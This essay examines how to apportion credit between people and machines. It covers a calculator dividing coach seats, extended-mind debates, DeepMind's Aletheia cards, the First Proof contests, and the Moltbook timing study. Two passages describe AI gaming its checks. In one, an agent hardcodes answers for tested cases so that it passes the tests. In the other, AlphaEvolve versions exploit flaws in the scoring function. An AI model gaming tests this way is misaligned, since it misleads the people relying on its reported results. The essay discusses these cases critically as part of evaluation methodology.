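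Hutchins (2008) also warns against crediting an individual with abilities that belong to a larger system. The warning is sound for machines, but it applies to people too. The teacher and her calculator can together divide 1,000 by 48 in two seconds, but she can't do it alone. And if Turing's machine copied the work of a person with pencil and paper, then a machine that divides replaces the person as well as the pencil for that task.

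A harder problem for Hutchins is deciding where the system ends. The coach booking also depended on the school's register, the coach company's seat count and the invention of decimal notation. In a later article, *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins proposes studying whole cultural ecosystems of thought. That may be the right way to understand how people think, but a navy can test a new protractor against the old one by keeping the same crew and chart and seeing whether the ship's position comes out more accurately. The navy learns something about the protractor even though the crew and chart are still necessary.

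### The work that users do without noticing

If the teacher checks her answer by multiplying 20.833333 by 48, a simple eight-digit calculator shows 999.99998. She takes this to mean 1,000 and hardly notices that she has corrected the machine. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that calculators seem to do arithmetic by themselves because their users are so good at repairing and completing what the machines do. Arithmetic as people practise it includes knowing what a sum is for and how exact the answer has to be. Collins compared intelligent machines to artificial organs, which work because the rest of the body makes up for their defects.

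Collins is right that the calculator's answer would be useless without the teacher's knowledge that nobody can hire 0.833333 of a coach. But his argument shows only that the teacher rounded the figure, which the calculator still produced. Machines also differ in how much repair their answers need. A good language model given the whole question in words will usually reply that the school needs 21 coaches, because 20 would leave 40 pupils behind. A tester can find out how much repair a machine needs by giving it the whole problem and letting nobody fix the answer.

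Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre, found that even using a photocopier takes a lot of human work. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she described people trying to make copies with a computerized guide. They talked, pointed and puzzled over what to do next, but the machine could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button. The users kept the exchange going by working out what each message might mean.

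Suchman's *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) examines accounts that present machines as acting on their own and leave out the people who make this possible. One example is Kismet, a robotic face built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In films, Kismet seemed to hold expressive exchanges with its designer, but when Suchman and other visitors tried it, they could not get it to respond in ways that made sense. Such films present the robot as the whole system, although the performance came from the robot together with someone who knew exactly how to behave with it.

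Suchman wanted people to notice that somebody always draws the boundary, and to ask who drew it and whom it leaves out. She did not conclude that machines do nothing. The people left out for the teacher's calculator include the engineers who designed its circuits and the workers who assembled it. None of them was there when it divided 1,000 by 48, so they belong in a record of how the calculator became able to divide, but not in the system that did this division.

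### Whether the calculator divides at all

The philosopher John Searle made a more basic objection in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). If he was right, the calculator doesn't really divide, so it has no share to measure.

Searle argued that computation, like money, depends on people. A coin has the same mass whatever anyone thinks about it, but it is money only because people treat it as money. Computation consists of operations on symbols, and nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. Inside the calculator there are only voltages, and somebody has to decide that a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. Searle concluded that a computation exists only relative to an observer. He added that if assigning symbols were enough for computation, the wall behind him would be running the word processor WordStar, because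 some pattern of moving molecules in it must match the structure of the program.

David Chalmers replied to arguments of this kind in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). We can match a wall to a program only by looking at what the molecules happened to do and inventing a code to fit. In a device that really carries out a computation, the parts cause one another to change in the right pattern, and they would also have done so for other inputs. If the teacher had typed 52 instead of 48, her calculator would have shown 19.230769, but nothing in the wall would have changed to give the new answer. The calculator has this causal structure whether or not anybody is looking.

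Searle had expected an answer like this. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought the main difficulty would remain, because people would still have to assign the symbols. His objection has some merit. Suppose a circuit's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true. If high means "false", the output of the same circuit is true when at least one input is true. We can't tell from the physics which of these operations the circuit performs.

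Searle was right that people supply the labels, but a calculator also works because of its physics, which determines how its outputs depend on its inputs. No consistent choice of labels would make a wall divide numbers. In a fair test, people decide what the inputs mean and which outputs count as correct before they see any output, so the result then depends on the machine. If the tester chooses the labels after seeing the output, almost anything can pass, and Searle's complaint is justified.

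### Whether the calculator is part of the teacher's mind

Andy Clark and David Chalmers drew the boundary differently in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They thought that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does work that we would call thinking inside the head. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything important in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, while Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook.

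Clark and Chalmers counted only some tools as part of a person's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. He also accepted the information earlier, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this mattered. A phone that the teacher carries everywhere meets these standards better than a calculator in a school drawer, which does poorly. But she has never seen the answer to 1,000 ÷ 48 before, so she can't have accepted and stored it earlier.

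Engelbart and Hutchins treat the teacher and the calculator as parts of a larger system, whereas Clark and Chalmers would count a suitable calculator as part of the teacher. The division would then be her own achievement, just as if she had done it in her head.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and in later work that being closely connected to something doesn't make it part of your mind. They joked that, on the view they were attacking, a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was connected to a mathematician. They also believed that real thinking involves representations whose meaning does not come from human convention. The ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only because people have agreed how to use letters.

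Clark answered that no single nerve cell thinks either. He was claiming only that the pencil could be part of a system that thinks. That seems a fair reply to the joke, but it doesn't settle which connections make a thing part of a mind and which merely make it useful.

A tester doesn't have to decide whether the calculator is part of the teacher's mind. Doctors can measure how well a pacemaker works without agreeing on whether it has become part of the patient's body. Likewise, a tester can time the teacher with and without the calculator, or test the calculator on its own. Even if the calculator is part of her mind, it is unusually easy to study separately because she can leave it at home.

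### Judging the surroundings or the process

Testers should look beyond the score, according to two proposals from 2026. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) imagine two agents that each fix a fault in a program. Both versions pass all the tests, but one agent removed the general cause of the fault, while the other wrote in answers for the cases that the tests covered. The agents get the same score, even though the second program is unreliable because the fault remains in cases that weren't tested.

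Cherep and colleagues put this in symbols. Let π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>B</sub> be the two agents' ways of acting, M the score and φ a property we care about, such as reliability under new conditions. If M(π<sub>A</sub>) = M(π<sub>B</sub>) but φ(π<sub>A</sub>) ≠ φ(π<sub>B</sub>), then the property cannot be inferred from the score. A tester then needs another measurement, such as an analysis of the agent's sequence of actions or an experiment that changes its surroundings to see whether its behaviour changes. In earlier experiments, members of the same team altered prices, ratings and other cues on shopping websites and found that leading AI agents were far more sensitive to them than human shoppers were.

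For this reason they want to judge the "agent-in-environment" instead of the model. They would keep ordinary benchmarks, which they think work well when the score measures what people want to know. Their proposal makes little difference for the calculator, which gives the same quotient in every classroom. It matters much more for an agent that may do well in one online shop and badly in another.

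Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, go further. They believe that intelligence *is* the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished answer is only a trace of it. They call two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs. Strong equivalence, in their sense, requires the processes to match on seven features:

- making attempts and revising them
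- returning to the same work over time
- coping with uncertainty
- responding to the material one is working on
- deciding which problems are worth solving
- being answerable to other people
- being changed by the work

They do not require a machine to use the same step-by-step procedure as a brain. A swarm of bees choosing a nest site can show some of the same features using a different procedure.

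To measure these features, they propose "process audits" that testers could give to both people and machines. In one audit, the solver receives a problem that sounds as if it has a single answer but lacks the information needed to find one, and the tester records whether the solver notices. Richardson and colleagues also rated nine kinds of AI system. They judged that most kinds really make and revise attempts, but that none decides for itself which problem is worth solving, because a person gives every system its objective.

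The calculator does badly on nearly all seven features. Some dividing circuits subtract too much and then add it back, but nobody would call that learning from failure. The teacher does better because she decided what the problem was. But if she books coaches every year, she may get the answer without any failed attempts or uncertainty, and her skill would earn her little credit in an audit of that afternoon. Richardson and colleagues accept that a solver with a worse answer could score higher than one with a better answer, but the school wants the right number of coaches. Information about process is very useful for predicting how a system will cope when the task changes, but this doesn't show that intelligence consists of process.

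We still need to draw a boundary around the system when we look at its process. Richardson and colleagues rate a system as working over time only if the solver itself carries earlier results forward, and not if it reads them back from notes. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of him, but Richardson and colleagues apparently would not, so Otto would fail their test. Astra's visible notes in the Standard harness would not count either. It is less clear whether the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved would count, because that depends on whether the solver is the model or the model with its harness.

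### Write the boundary down

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis offers a compact way to do this. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, writes y = C[S](x), where S is the system under test, C is the context around it, x is the input and y is the output. A success criterion, P(x, y), says whether that output is good enough for that input. One system can replace another in a given context if it succeeds on every input where the other one does:

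P(t, C[S₂](t)) ⇒ P(t, C[S₁](t)) for every input t

Here S₁ is the replacement and S₂ is the system it replaces. Testers can usually try only some of the possible inputs, so they collect evidence that the condition holds but do not prove it. Sifakis adds that speed may have to be part of the comparison, because a system that gives the right answer too late may be useless.

Suppose success in the coach problem means that every pupil has a seat and the school pays for no unnecessary coach. If S is the calculator and C includes the teacher, who types in the numbers and rounds up, the calculator could replace a clerk who does long division for her. If S is the teacher with her calculator and C is the school office that asked for the booking, the pair succeeds. If S is the calculator and C includes nobody to type or round, the calculator fails, though a language model that can read the office's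 request might succeed there. These verdicts are consistent because each is about a different system or context.

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides a card for documenting tests of systems in which people work with AI, and it already covers part of this information. Researchers must first state whether they are evaluating the model or the system as a whole, including the interface. This is a sensible start, but the answer "the system as a whole" can still leave out a person who corrects the output, or a harness with more memory than its rivals.

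A fuller rule would be: *with every score, state what was inside the boundary, what surrounded it, what counted as success, and what any person could do between the start of the task and the verdict. When using two scores to compare two systems, keep everything the same except the part being compared.*

For the teacher, the claim becomes "a pocket calculator, with a person choosing the operation and rounding the result, found the right number of coaches". For Astra, it becomes "GPT-6 Astra at its high reasoning setting, in a harness that kept its private reasoning between requests, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with nobody helping it during the games". These are clumsier than "the calculator worked it out" and "Astra scored 99.9%", but they show which system produced the result.

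## List what people contributed, including what was not disclosed

A teacher who enters a pupil's poem in a competition may have suggested the subject, corrected the spelling and picked it out of thirty. The judges can't tell any of this from the poem, so to learn how well the pupil writes, they have to ask the teacher what she did. Someone judging a machine likewise has to ask the people around it what they did.

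### Six questions to answer

For any piece of work in which a machine played a part, the record should answer six questions:

1. Who chose the problem, and how many others did they try?
2. Who wrote the prompts, and what was in them?
3. Who supplied the ideas that made the solution work?
4. Who found and corrected the errors?
5. Who picked this result, and what happened to the rest?
6. Who wrote the final version?

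The best evidence of what people contributed is the raw prompts and outputs, because people easily forget a hint they gave three days ago. When the question is who corrected the errors, "nobody" and "unknown" are different answers. If nobody did, the machine deserves credit for getting things right, but if it's unknown whether anyone did, we can't tell whether the machine deserves that credit.

Prompts are hard to separate from ideas, because a prompt can contain an idea. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, scores each new version and builds on the good ones. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. For each experiment, people had to supply a problem statement, a simple starting program and a scoring function.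 They also had to watch for versions that scored higher by exploiting a fault in the scoring function.

Specialists at DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to study how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping, in a space of many dimensions. They found that it did better when they asked for a search with a time limit, and let it improve the search and the arrangement together, than when they asked for the best arrangement directly. DeepMind later built lessons like this into an assistant that helps new users set up their experiments. A mathematician can now describe her problem in plain language and honestly report that she gave no hints, although the assistant has passed on what other people took months to learn.

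### DeepMind's scale and card for mathematics

Another group at Google DeepMind built Aletheia, an agent for mathematical research. One part writes a solution, another checks it for faults and a third revises it, repeating this until the checker approves the solution or the system reaches a limit. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia's results and propose a scale for reporting any mathematics done with AI. They modelled the scale on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, but gave it two axes.

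The axis for autonomy has three letters. H means that people produced the core mathematics and the AI did minor work, such as searching the literature. C means that both contributed something essential. A means that the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human help. The other axis is for significance:

| Level | What the result is worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for a contest or a student exercise |
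| 1 | New, but too slight for a research paper |
| 2 | Publishable in a respectable research journal |
| 3 | A major advance, fit for one of the five leading general journals |
| 4 | A landmark that comes once in a generation |

Two axes are better than one because an AI may do something trivial alone or something important with a lot of help. Feng and colleagues rate none of their own results above level 2. They warn that an A2 result doesn't mean AI has caught up with professional mathematicians, because level 2 covers nearly everything they publish.

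The letters don't show clearly what the AI contributed. If talking to an AI leads a mathematician to a key idea that the AI didn't have, the paper gets an H, even if the research would never have happened otherwise. Another paper also gets an H, although Aletheia improved on every bound people had found for one of the paper's steps. The reasons given are that this was a minor part of the paper and that the human authors could have supplied it themselves. The letter therefore depends partly on a guess about what people would have managed without the machine, so it is safer to list what each side did.

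Feng and colleagues propose such a list, which they call a human-AI interaction card. The card lists the main exchanges in order and links to the full prompts and outputs. Their clearest example is a paper on eigenweights, numbers that determine the exact form of a general formula in arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng and two other mathematicians had calculated some of these numbers but didn't know how to find them all.

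The published card has only three exchanges. A person asked Aletheia for the eigenweights of one family of groups, called type A, and it gave a correct solution. The person then asked about types C and D, and Aletheia solved both with variants of the same method. With the rest of the paper's history added, the six questions have these answers:

| Question | The eigenweights paper |
|---|---|
| Problem | People chose it. It came from earlier research by Feng and his two co-authors |
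| Prompts | People wrote three requests, for types A, C and D |
| Ideas | Aletheia supplied them, using methods from a field those mathematicians did not know well |
| Errors | Nobody had to correct any. Feng and colleagues rate all three solutions fully correct |
| Selection | People chose to pursue it after an earlier AI model had solved a special case |
| Writing | Feng wrote the paper from Aletheia's output |

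Feng and colleagues rate this paper A2. The A seems fair for the mathematics, although they are rating their own system. They had a person write the paper because they believe only people can be accountable for its contents.

The answer on selection matters more. The paper came out of a wider effort to test AI on research problems, and the AI made no progress alone on most of them. The card is therefore good evidence that Aletheia can do work of this kind, but not of how often it can.

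The card also omits the engineers who designed Aletheia. Feng and colleagues gave the same three prompts to Deep Think, an earlier DeepMind system, using the same underlying model and about the same amount of computing, and it failed on all three. The model's success depended on its harness, so some of the credit belongs to the way people arranged the writing, checking and revising.

### Ten problems and two sets of answers

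In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published ten problems from their own research. They had solved all ten but had not published the solutions. *First Proof* (2026) explains that they wanted to know how well AI could solve research problems "without an expert in the loop". They gave everyone about a week to solve the problems and did not check how anyone worked.

DeepMind pasted the problems into Aletheia verbatim and used a prompt fixed in advance to extract the answers. Aletheia offered solutions to six of the ten problems and none to the other four. Most of the experts DeepMind consulted judged all six correct, although two of the seven experts on one problem disagreed. DeepMind ran Aletheia twice, with different underlying models, and counted the better answer to each problem. One run solved four problems and the other five. Feng and colleagues publish both sets of results, so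 readers can see how much choosing the better answers added.

OpenAI submitted answers to all ten problems and believes that at least five are probably correct. According to Feng and colleagues, OpenAI admitted to "undisclosed human guidance". DeepMind competes with OpenAI, so it is worth reading what OpenAI itself wrote. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision", which included several kinds of help:

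- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
- For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

OpenAI was also still training the model that week, and the model solved more problems as training went on. OpenAI concedes that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

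This account is fairly frank, so the word "undisclosed" is somewhat unfair. But OpenAI doesn't specify which proofs received which kind of help. It published example prompts meant to simulate what its staff did, rather than a transcript. Suggesting a promising strategy might make no difference, or it might be the most important step in the proof. OpenAI's five included problems 4 and 6, for which Aletheia gave no answer. If the model found those proofs by itself, that is impressive, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. The score of six to five is therefore a poor guide to which machine is better at mathematics.

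### When the organisers ran the tests

The organisers had the same difficulty with other entries. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that they sometimes could not tell how much the AI had done on its own and how much had depended on mathematicians' guidance. For the next round, they ran every test themselves.

In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers put each system on a fresh rented computer, gave it a file with ten new problems, and collected whatever it had produced within 24 hours. Nobody could send it a hint during that time. About 30 mathematicians then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The organisers describe the autonomy of the systems as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. At least one of the four systems solved seven of the ten problems.

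The organisers tested only models that the public could use and turned down offers to test more advanced ones that companies had not released. So they know much more about how the answers were produced, but less about the best that AI could do at the time.

In a third round, in October 2026, five systems had 24 hours each and no human input. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and that ProofCouncil, a harness built by an academic team, solved nine. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Astra among the five models that ProofCouncil uses. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, about fifty times Astra's $36. People had also worked out ProofCouncil's design beforehand, so testing it without an operator does not remove its builders' contribution.

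Combining these rounds into one success rate would be a mistake. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the problems and the scoring both changed between the second and third, when wrong answers began to lose marks.

The record should also include who graded the work and when. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the system Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second round. An AI model verified nine of those passes, whereas the official entries had to satisfy human referees. The tenth was a partial result. The claim appeared months after the organisers put the human solutions online.

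### What companies report about their own results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, and that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all the results. From this we learn a good deal about who chose the problems, how many attempts failed, and how little people steered the model.

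But the best-known result in the collection was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and Zvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that it was one of the few results that needed more than the single prompt. A description that fits nearly all 722 manuscripts may not fit the best-known one, so each important result needs its own card.

Sometimes the record isn't public. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of a famous problem about the mathematical foundations of physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The company may have good reasons to check the proof first, but until it publishes the proof and the prompts, outsiders can't judge how much the model contributed.

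### Two disputes over credit

In September 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true, because "helped to discover" covers a wide range of contributions. If the group had already told Claude the main finding, the group supplied the idea and Claude may only have developed it. If Claude drew a conclusion that was not in the group's findings, it contributed something new, though it could not have done so without their four years of work. Comparing what the group gave Claude with what Claude gave back would show which happened more reliably than an announcement from either side.

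A dispute about mathematics would be harder to settle. In the same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies it. A log of prompts might not be enough to settle this, since a model can also pick up ideas in training. Someone would have to search the training data, which outsiders can't access.

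### Counting who decided what

Nobody can write a card by hand for every session of a popular product, but Anthropic did something similar automatically in its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript, labeled each one as planning or execution, and attributed it to the person or to Claude. The study then averaged the shares from each session, which credited people with about 70% of the planning and 20% of the execution.

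Suppose a shop owner asks for a web page that sells gift cards. She decides what the page is for, that it must take card payments, and that it is finished when a test purchase works. Claude decides to leave refunds for later. She has made three of the four planning decisions, or 75%. She also insists on a particular programming language, and Claude makes five other decisions about files and code. She has therefore made one of the six execution decisions, or 17%.

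Combining these gives her four decisions out of ten, or 40%, but that number depends on how finely the model divides the work. If the model had divided the same coding work into 21 decisions instead of six, with one still hers, her combined share would be 4 out of 25, or 16%. Her share of the planning would still be 75%, which is a good reason to keep the two kinds apart, although each separate share also depends on how finely the model divides the work.

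Anthropic also counted Claude's actions after each message, which doesn't require judging who made each decision. Claude took about eight actions per message when people made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. These figures are consistent with the shares measuring something real, although Anthropic grouped the sessions using the same model's reading of the transcripts.

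The method relies on transcripts, which don't include what the shop owner decided over breakfast or the advice her nephew gave her. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic says are a substantial part of all use. The model that attributes the decisions can make mistakes. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions, but two models could make the same mistake. Having people label a few hundred sessions would be a better check.

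### Looking for people nobody mentioned

Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and declaring humanity obsolete. Some well-known people in technology took this as an early sign that machines were becoming independent of people.

Observers soon had reason to suspect that people were involved. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected. About 17,000 human accounts were running the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed to have. Journalists at 404 Media found that anyone could use the database to post as any agent. These findings show that people could have written the posts, but not that they did.

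Li tried to find out from the timing of the posts. The agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a schedule, at least four hours apart in Moltbook's case. An agent that follows the schedule should post at fairly even intervals, but a person who prompts it whenever they like will make the intervals uneven.

Li measured the unevenness with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of the gaps (roughly, how far they typically are from their average) divided by the average gap:

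coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ mean

Suppose an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean is 4. The differences from the mean are 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, and their squares add up to 2. Dividing by the five gaps gives 0.4, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.63 hours. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives 0.16.

Now suppose the gaps are 0.2, 9, 1, 14 and 0.8 hours. The mean is 5 hours, the squared differences from it add up to 153.68, and the standard deviation is 5.54 hours. The coefficient of variation is 1.11.

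Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1.0 as influenced by people. Of the 55,932 agents in the data, 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people. None of the six topics that made Moltbook famous began with an agent that posted regularly. The posts about consciousness and those about the crustacean religion both began with agents that posted irregularly.

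Agents also wrote a lot about "my human", which Li traced to a different human contribution, the instruction file Moltbook gave every agent. It included a suggestion to share something the agent had helped its human with that day.

### Why regular timing does not prove independence

A person can write five posts in one evening and have software publish them exactly four hours apart. The coefficient will be zero, although the agent wrote nothing. More commonly, an agent may write its own posts on schedule using a personality and list of topics its owner gave it. Regular timing is evidence that nobody triggered each post by hand, but we can't use it to determine who chose what to write.

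Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was involved either. OpenClaw agents decide each time they wake whether to post. If an agent wakes every four hours but once finds nothing worth posting for a whole day, the gaps between its posts might be 4, 4, 28, 4 and 4 hours. The coefficient of variation is 1.09, so Li's method would count the agent as influenced by people.

Li checked the timing against other signs of human involvement, such as advertising, phrases about completing a task, and exaggerated talk about being an AI. If the timing and these signs both detected human prompting, they should usually have identified the same agents, but Li found no significant association between them (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Li concludes that they measure different aspects of human influence, but one or both may not measure it at all.

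This left a shutdown as the main test. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after the security breach, and when it returned, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the paper's times are about 68 hours apart. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that agents run by people came back first. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Li says the scheduled agents returned before the human operators.

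The shutdown may also have distorted the timing. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with ten such gaps and one 68-hour gap for the shutdown, would have a coefficient of 1.87, well into the irregular range. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. If it stayed in, agents that were active before the shutdown and came back quickly would tend to look irregular no matter who was running them. That could explain much of the 87.7%.

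Li acknowledges that nobody had a set of posts of known origin, and that people could imitate a schedule. Li finished the study in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The 15.3% and 54.8% are best understood as the shares of agents that posted regularly and irregularly.

There is some independent evidence of human involvement. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. Agents running on their owners' laptops might show the same pattern, since that is when the laptops are on. All this makes it unwise to credit AI with the famous posts, but it doesn't show how many of them people wrote.

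### People operating machines from somewhere else

In October 2025 Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a household robot made by 1X. It fetched water from a fridge and put dishes in a dishwasher while a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled its movements. 1X was open about this, and planned to have people operate customers' robots remotely for jobs the robots had not yet learned. But anyone who saw only a short clip of NEO loading the dishwasher could easily have thought that the robot had recognized the dishes and decided where to put them.

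Other companies have allegedly hidden human help. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors allege that almost none of the purchases were automated and that workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

Checking whether the right shoes arrived would not have exposed this, because a person can order shoes too. An investor would have had to watch the system at work, or run it where nobody else could reach it. First Proof isolated its systems this way by blocking incoming connections from everyone except its own staff. Its computers still had to send requests over the internet to models on the companies' servers, which may be why the organisers wrote "near-guaranteed" and not "guaranteed".

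### The people whose work the machine learned from

In *There Is No A.I.*, a New Yorker essay from April 2023, Lanier, who had called computers inert tools in 2010, wrote about another overlooked group, the people whose writing and pictures are used to train large language models. He argued that such a model is really a new form of collaboration among these people. He wanted systems to trace each valuable output back to the people who had influenced it most, so that they could get recognition and perhaps payment. If someone asked for a film about their children having adventures among talking cats in an oil-painted world, certain painters, cat portraitists, actors and writers might prove essential.

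For example, Problem 2 in the second round of First Proof resembled one that its author, Richard Schwartz, had already solved and published. Three systems solved the new problem by adapting his earlier proof. Abouzaid and colleagues report that several solutions borrowed his phrasing, his invented terms and the letters he used as labels, without citing him. The systems may have learned his paper in training or found it during the test. Either way, he supplied the central idea, but a list of what each person typed would omit him.

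A human mathematician who adapted Schwartz's proof, as the machines did, would deserve credit for the adaptation but would need to cite him. The machines deserve the same credit, and their solutions should have cited him. For Problem 5, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. Thousands of mathematicians had helped teach that system what it knew, as they help teach every student, but none of them had given it that proof.

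Lanier accepted that tracing might at first identify only the few people who mattered most to a particular result. That is enough for a record of this kind, which should list the closest earlier work anyone can find and what the machine added to it.

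## Check that the reader is not supplying the intelligence

A log of prompts and outputs records what people typed, but not their facial expressions or how generously they read the answers. People who interpret a machine's output can make the machine look more intelligent by unintentionally giving it cues, finding sense in output that contains little, or keeping only the successes. Honest people can do all three, so asking them to be careful isn't enough to prevent it.

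### The horse that watched his questioners

In 1904 crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Hans do arithmetic. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery and found none. Hans could answer strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out secret signals from his owner.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled trials, described in his 1907 book, translated as *Clever Hans*. In some trials the questioner knew the answer. In others he didn't, for example when he held up a number card without looking at it. Pfungst also had two men each whisper a number to Hans for him to add, so neither man knew the total. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong when the questioner didn't. He also failed when blinkers kept him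 from seeing the questioner.

Pfungst found that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and that this cued Hans to start tapping. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads rose very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could make Hans start and stop by making these movements on purpose, without asking anything. He then took the horse's part, tapping while other people thought of a number, and could usually tell from their movements when to stop.

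So Hans did have an impressive ability, which was to read people. The commission had looked for a cheat, but there wasn't one. Pfungst found the answer by changing what the questioner knew while keeping the question the same.

People can give a chatbot cues too. Suppose a tester asks yes-or-no questions and types "Are you sure?" only after a wrong answer. A program that guesses at random and changes its answer whenever it receives that message will finish with a perfect score. If the tester asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the same program will get about half the questions right. A tester who doesn't know the answers, or who sends only messages written in advance, can't give this cue.

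### What ELIZA's users filled in

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for a keyword and rearranged the sentence according to a rule. If someone typed that she was unhappy about her job, it could ask how long she had been unhappy about it. When it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on."

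Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption. Some people were hard to convince that no person was replying. He later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

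*Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, describes an experiment in which students asked someone they believed was a counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers came from a table of random numbers. Many students still found the advice thoughtful, and when two answers contradicted each other, they worked out what the counsellor must have meant.

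This problem is narrower than Searle's, which is that symbols mean nothing until people assign them a meaning. A tester can measure how far users are supplying the sense by secretly showing them some replies that the program wrote to somebody else. If the borrowed replies seem as apt as the real ones, the sense is coming from the users. ELIZA would do better in this test than Garfinkel's random counsellor, because its question about one user's job would look odd to another, though its "Please go on" would fit nearly anywhere.

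It also helps to choose tasks in which the answer has to work in practice. A sympathetic reader can find wisdom in a vague remark about boats, but if the computer books 20 coaches with 48 seats each for 1,000 pupils, 40 pupils will have no seat, however generously she interprets the answer.

### Whether the judges' standards have fallen

Turing proposed that a machine should count as thinking if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person can't tell which is which. Lanier, in *Mindless Thought Experiments*, argues that a machine could pass this test either because the computer has become more like a person or because the person has become more like a computer. In a passage from *You Are Not a Gadget* quoted in The New Atlantis, he adds that people can't tell whether the machine has become smarter or they have "just lowered" their own standards.

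Jaron Lanier's main example of people adapting to a program, in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, is credit scoring. People borrow money they don't need so that a simple program will rate them as reliable. He suspects that people also adapt to programs that teach children and to the language-teaching robots he called puppetry. People are easily fooled here, he says, because nobody understands very well how children learn. He thinks people adapt more readily when they are told that a program is intelligent.

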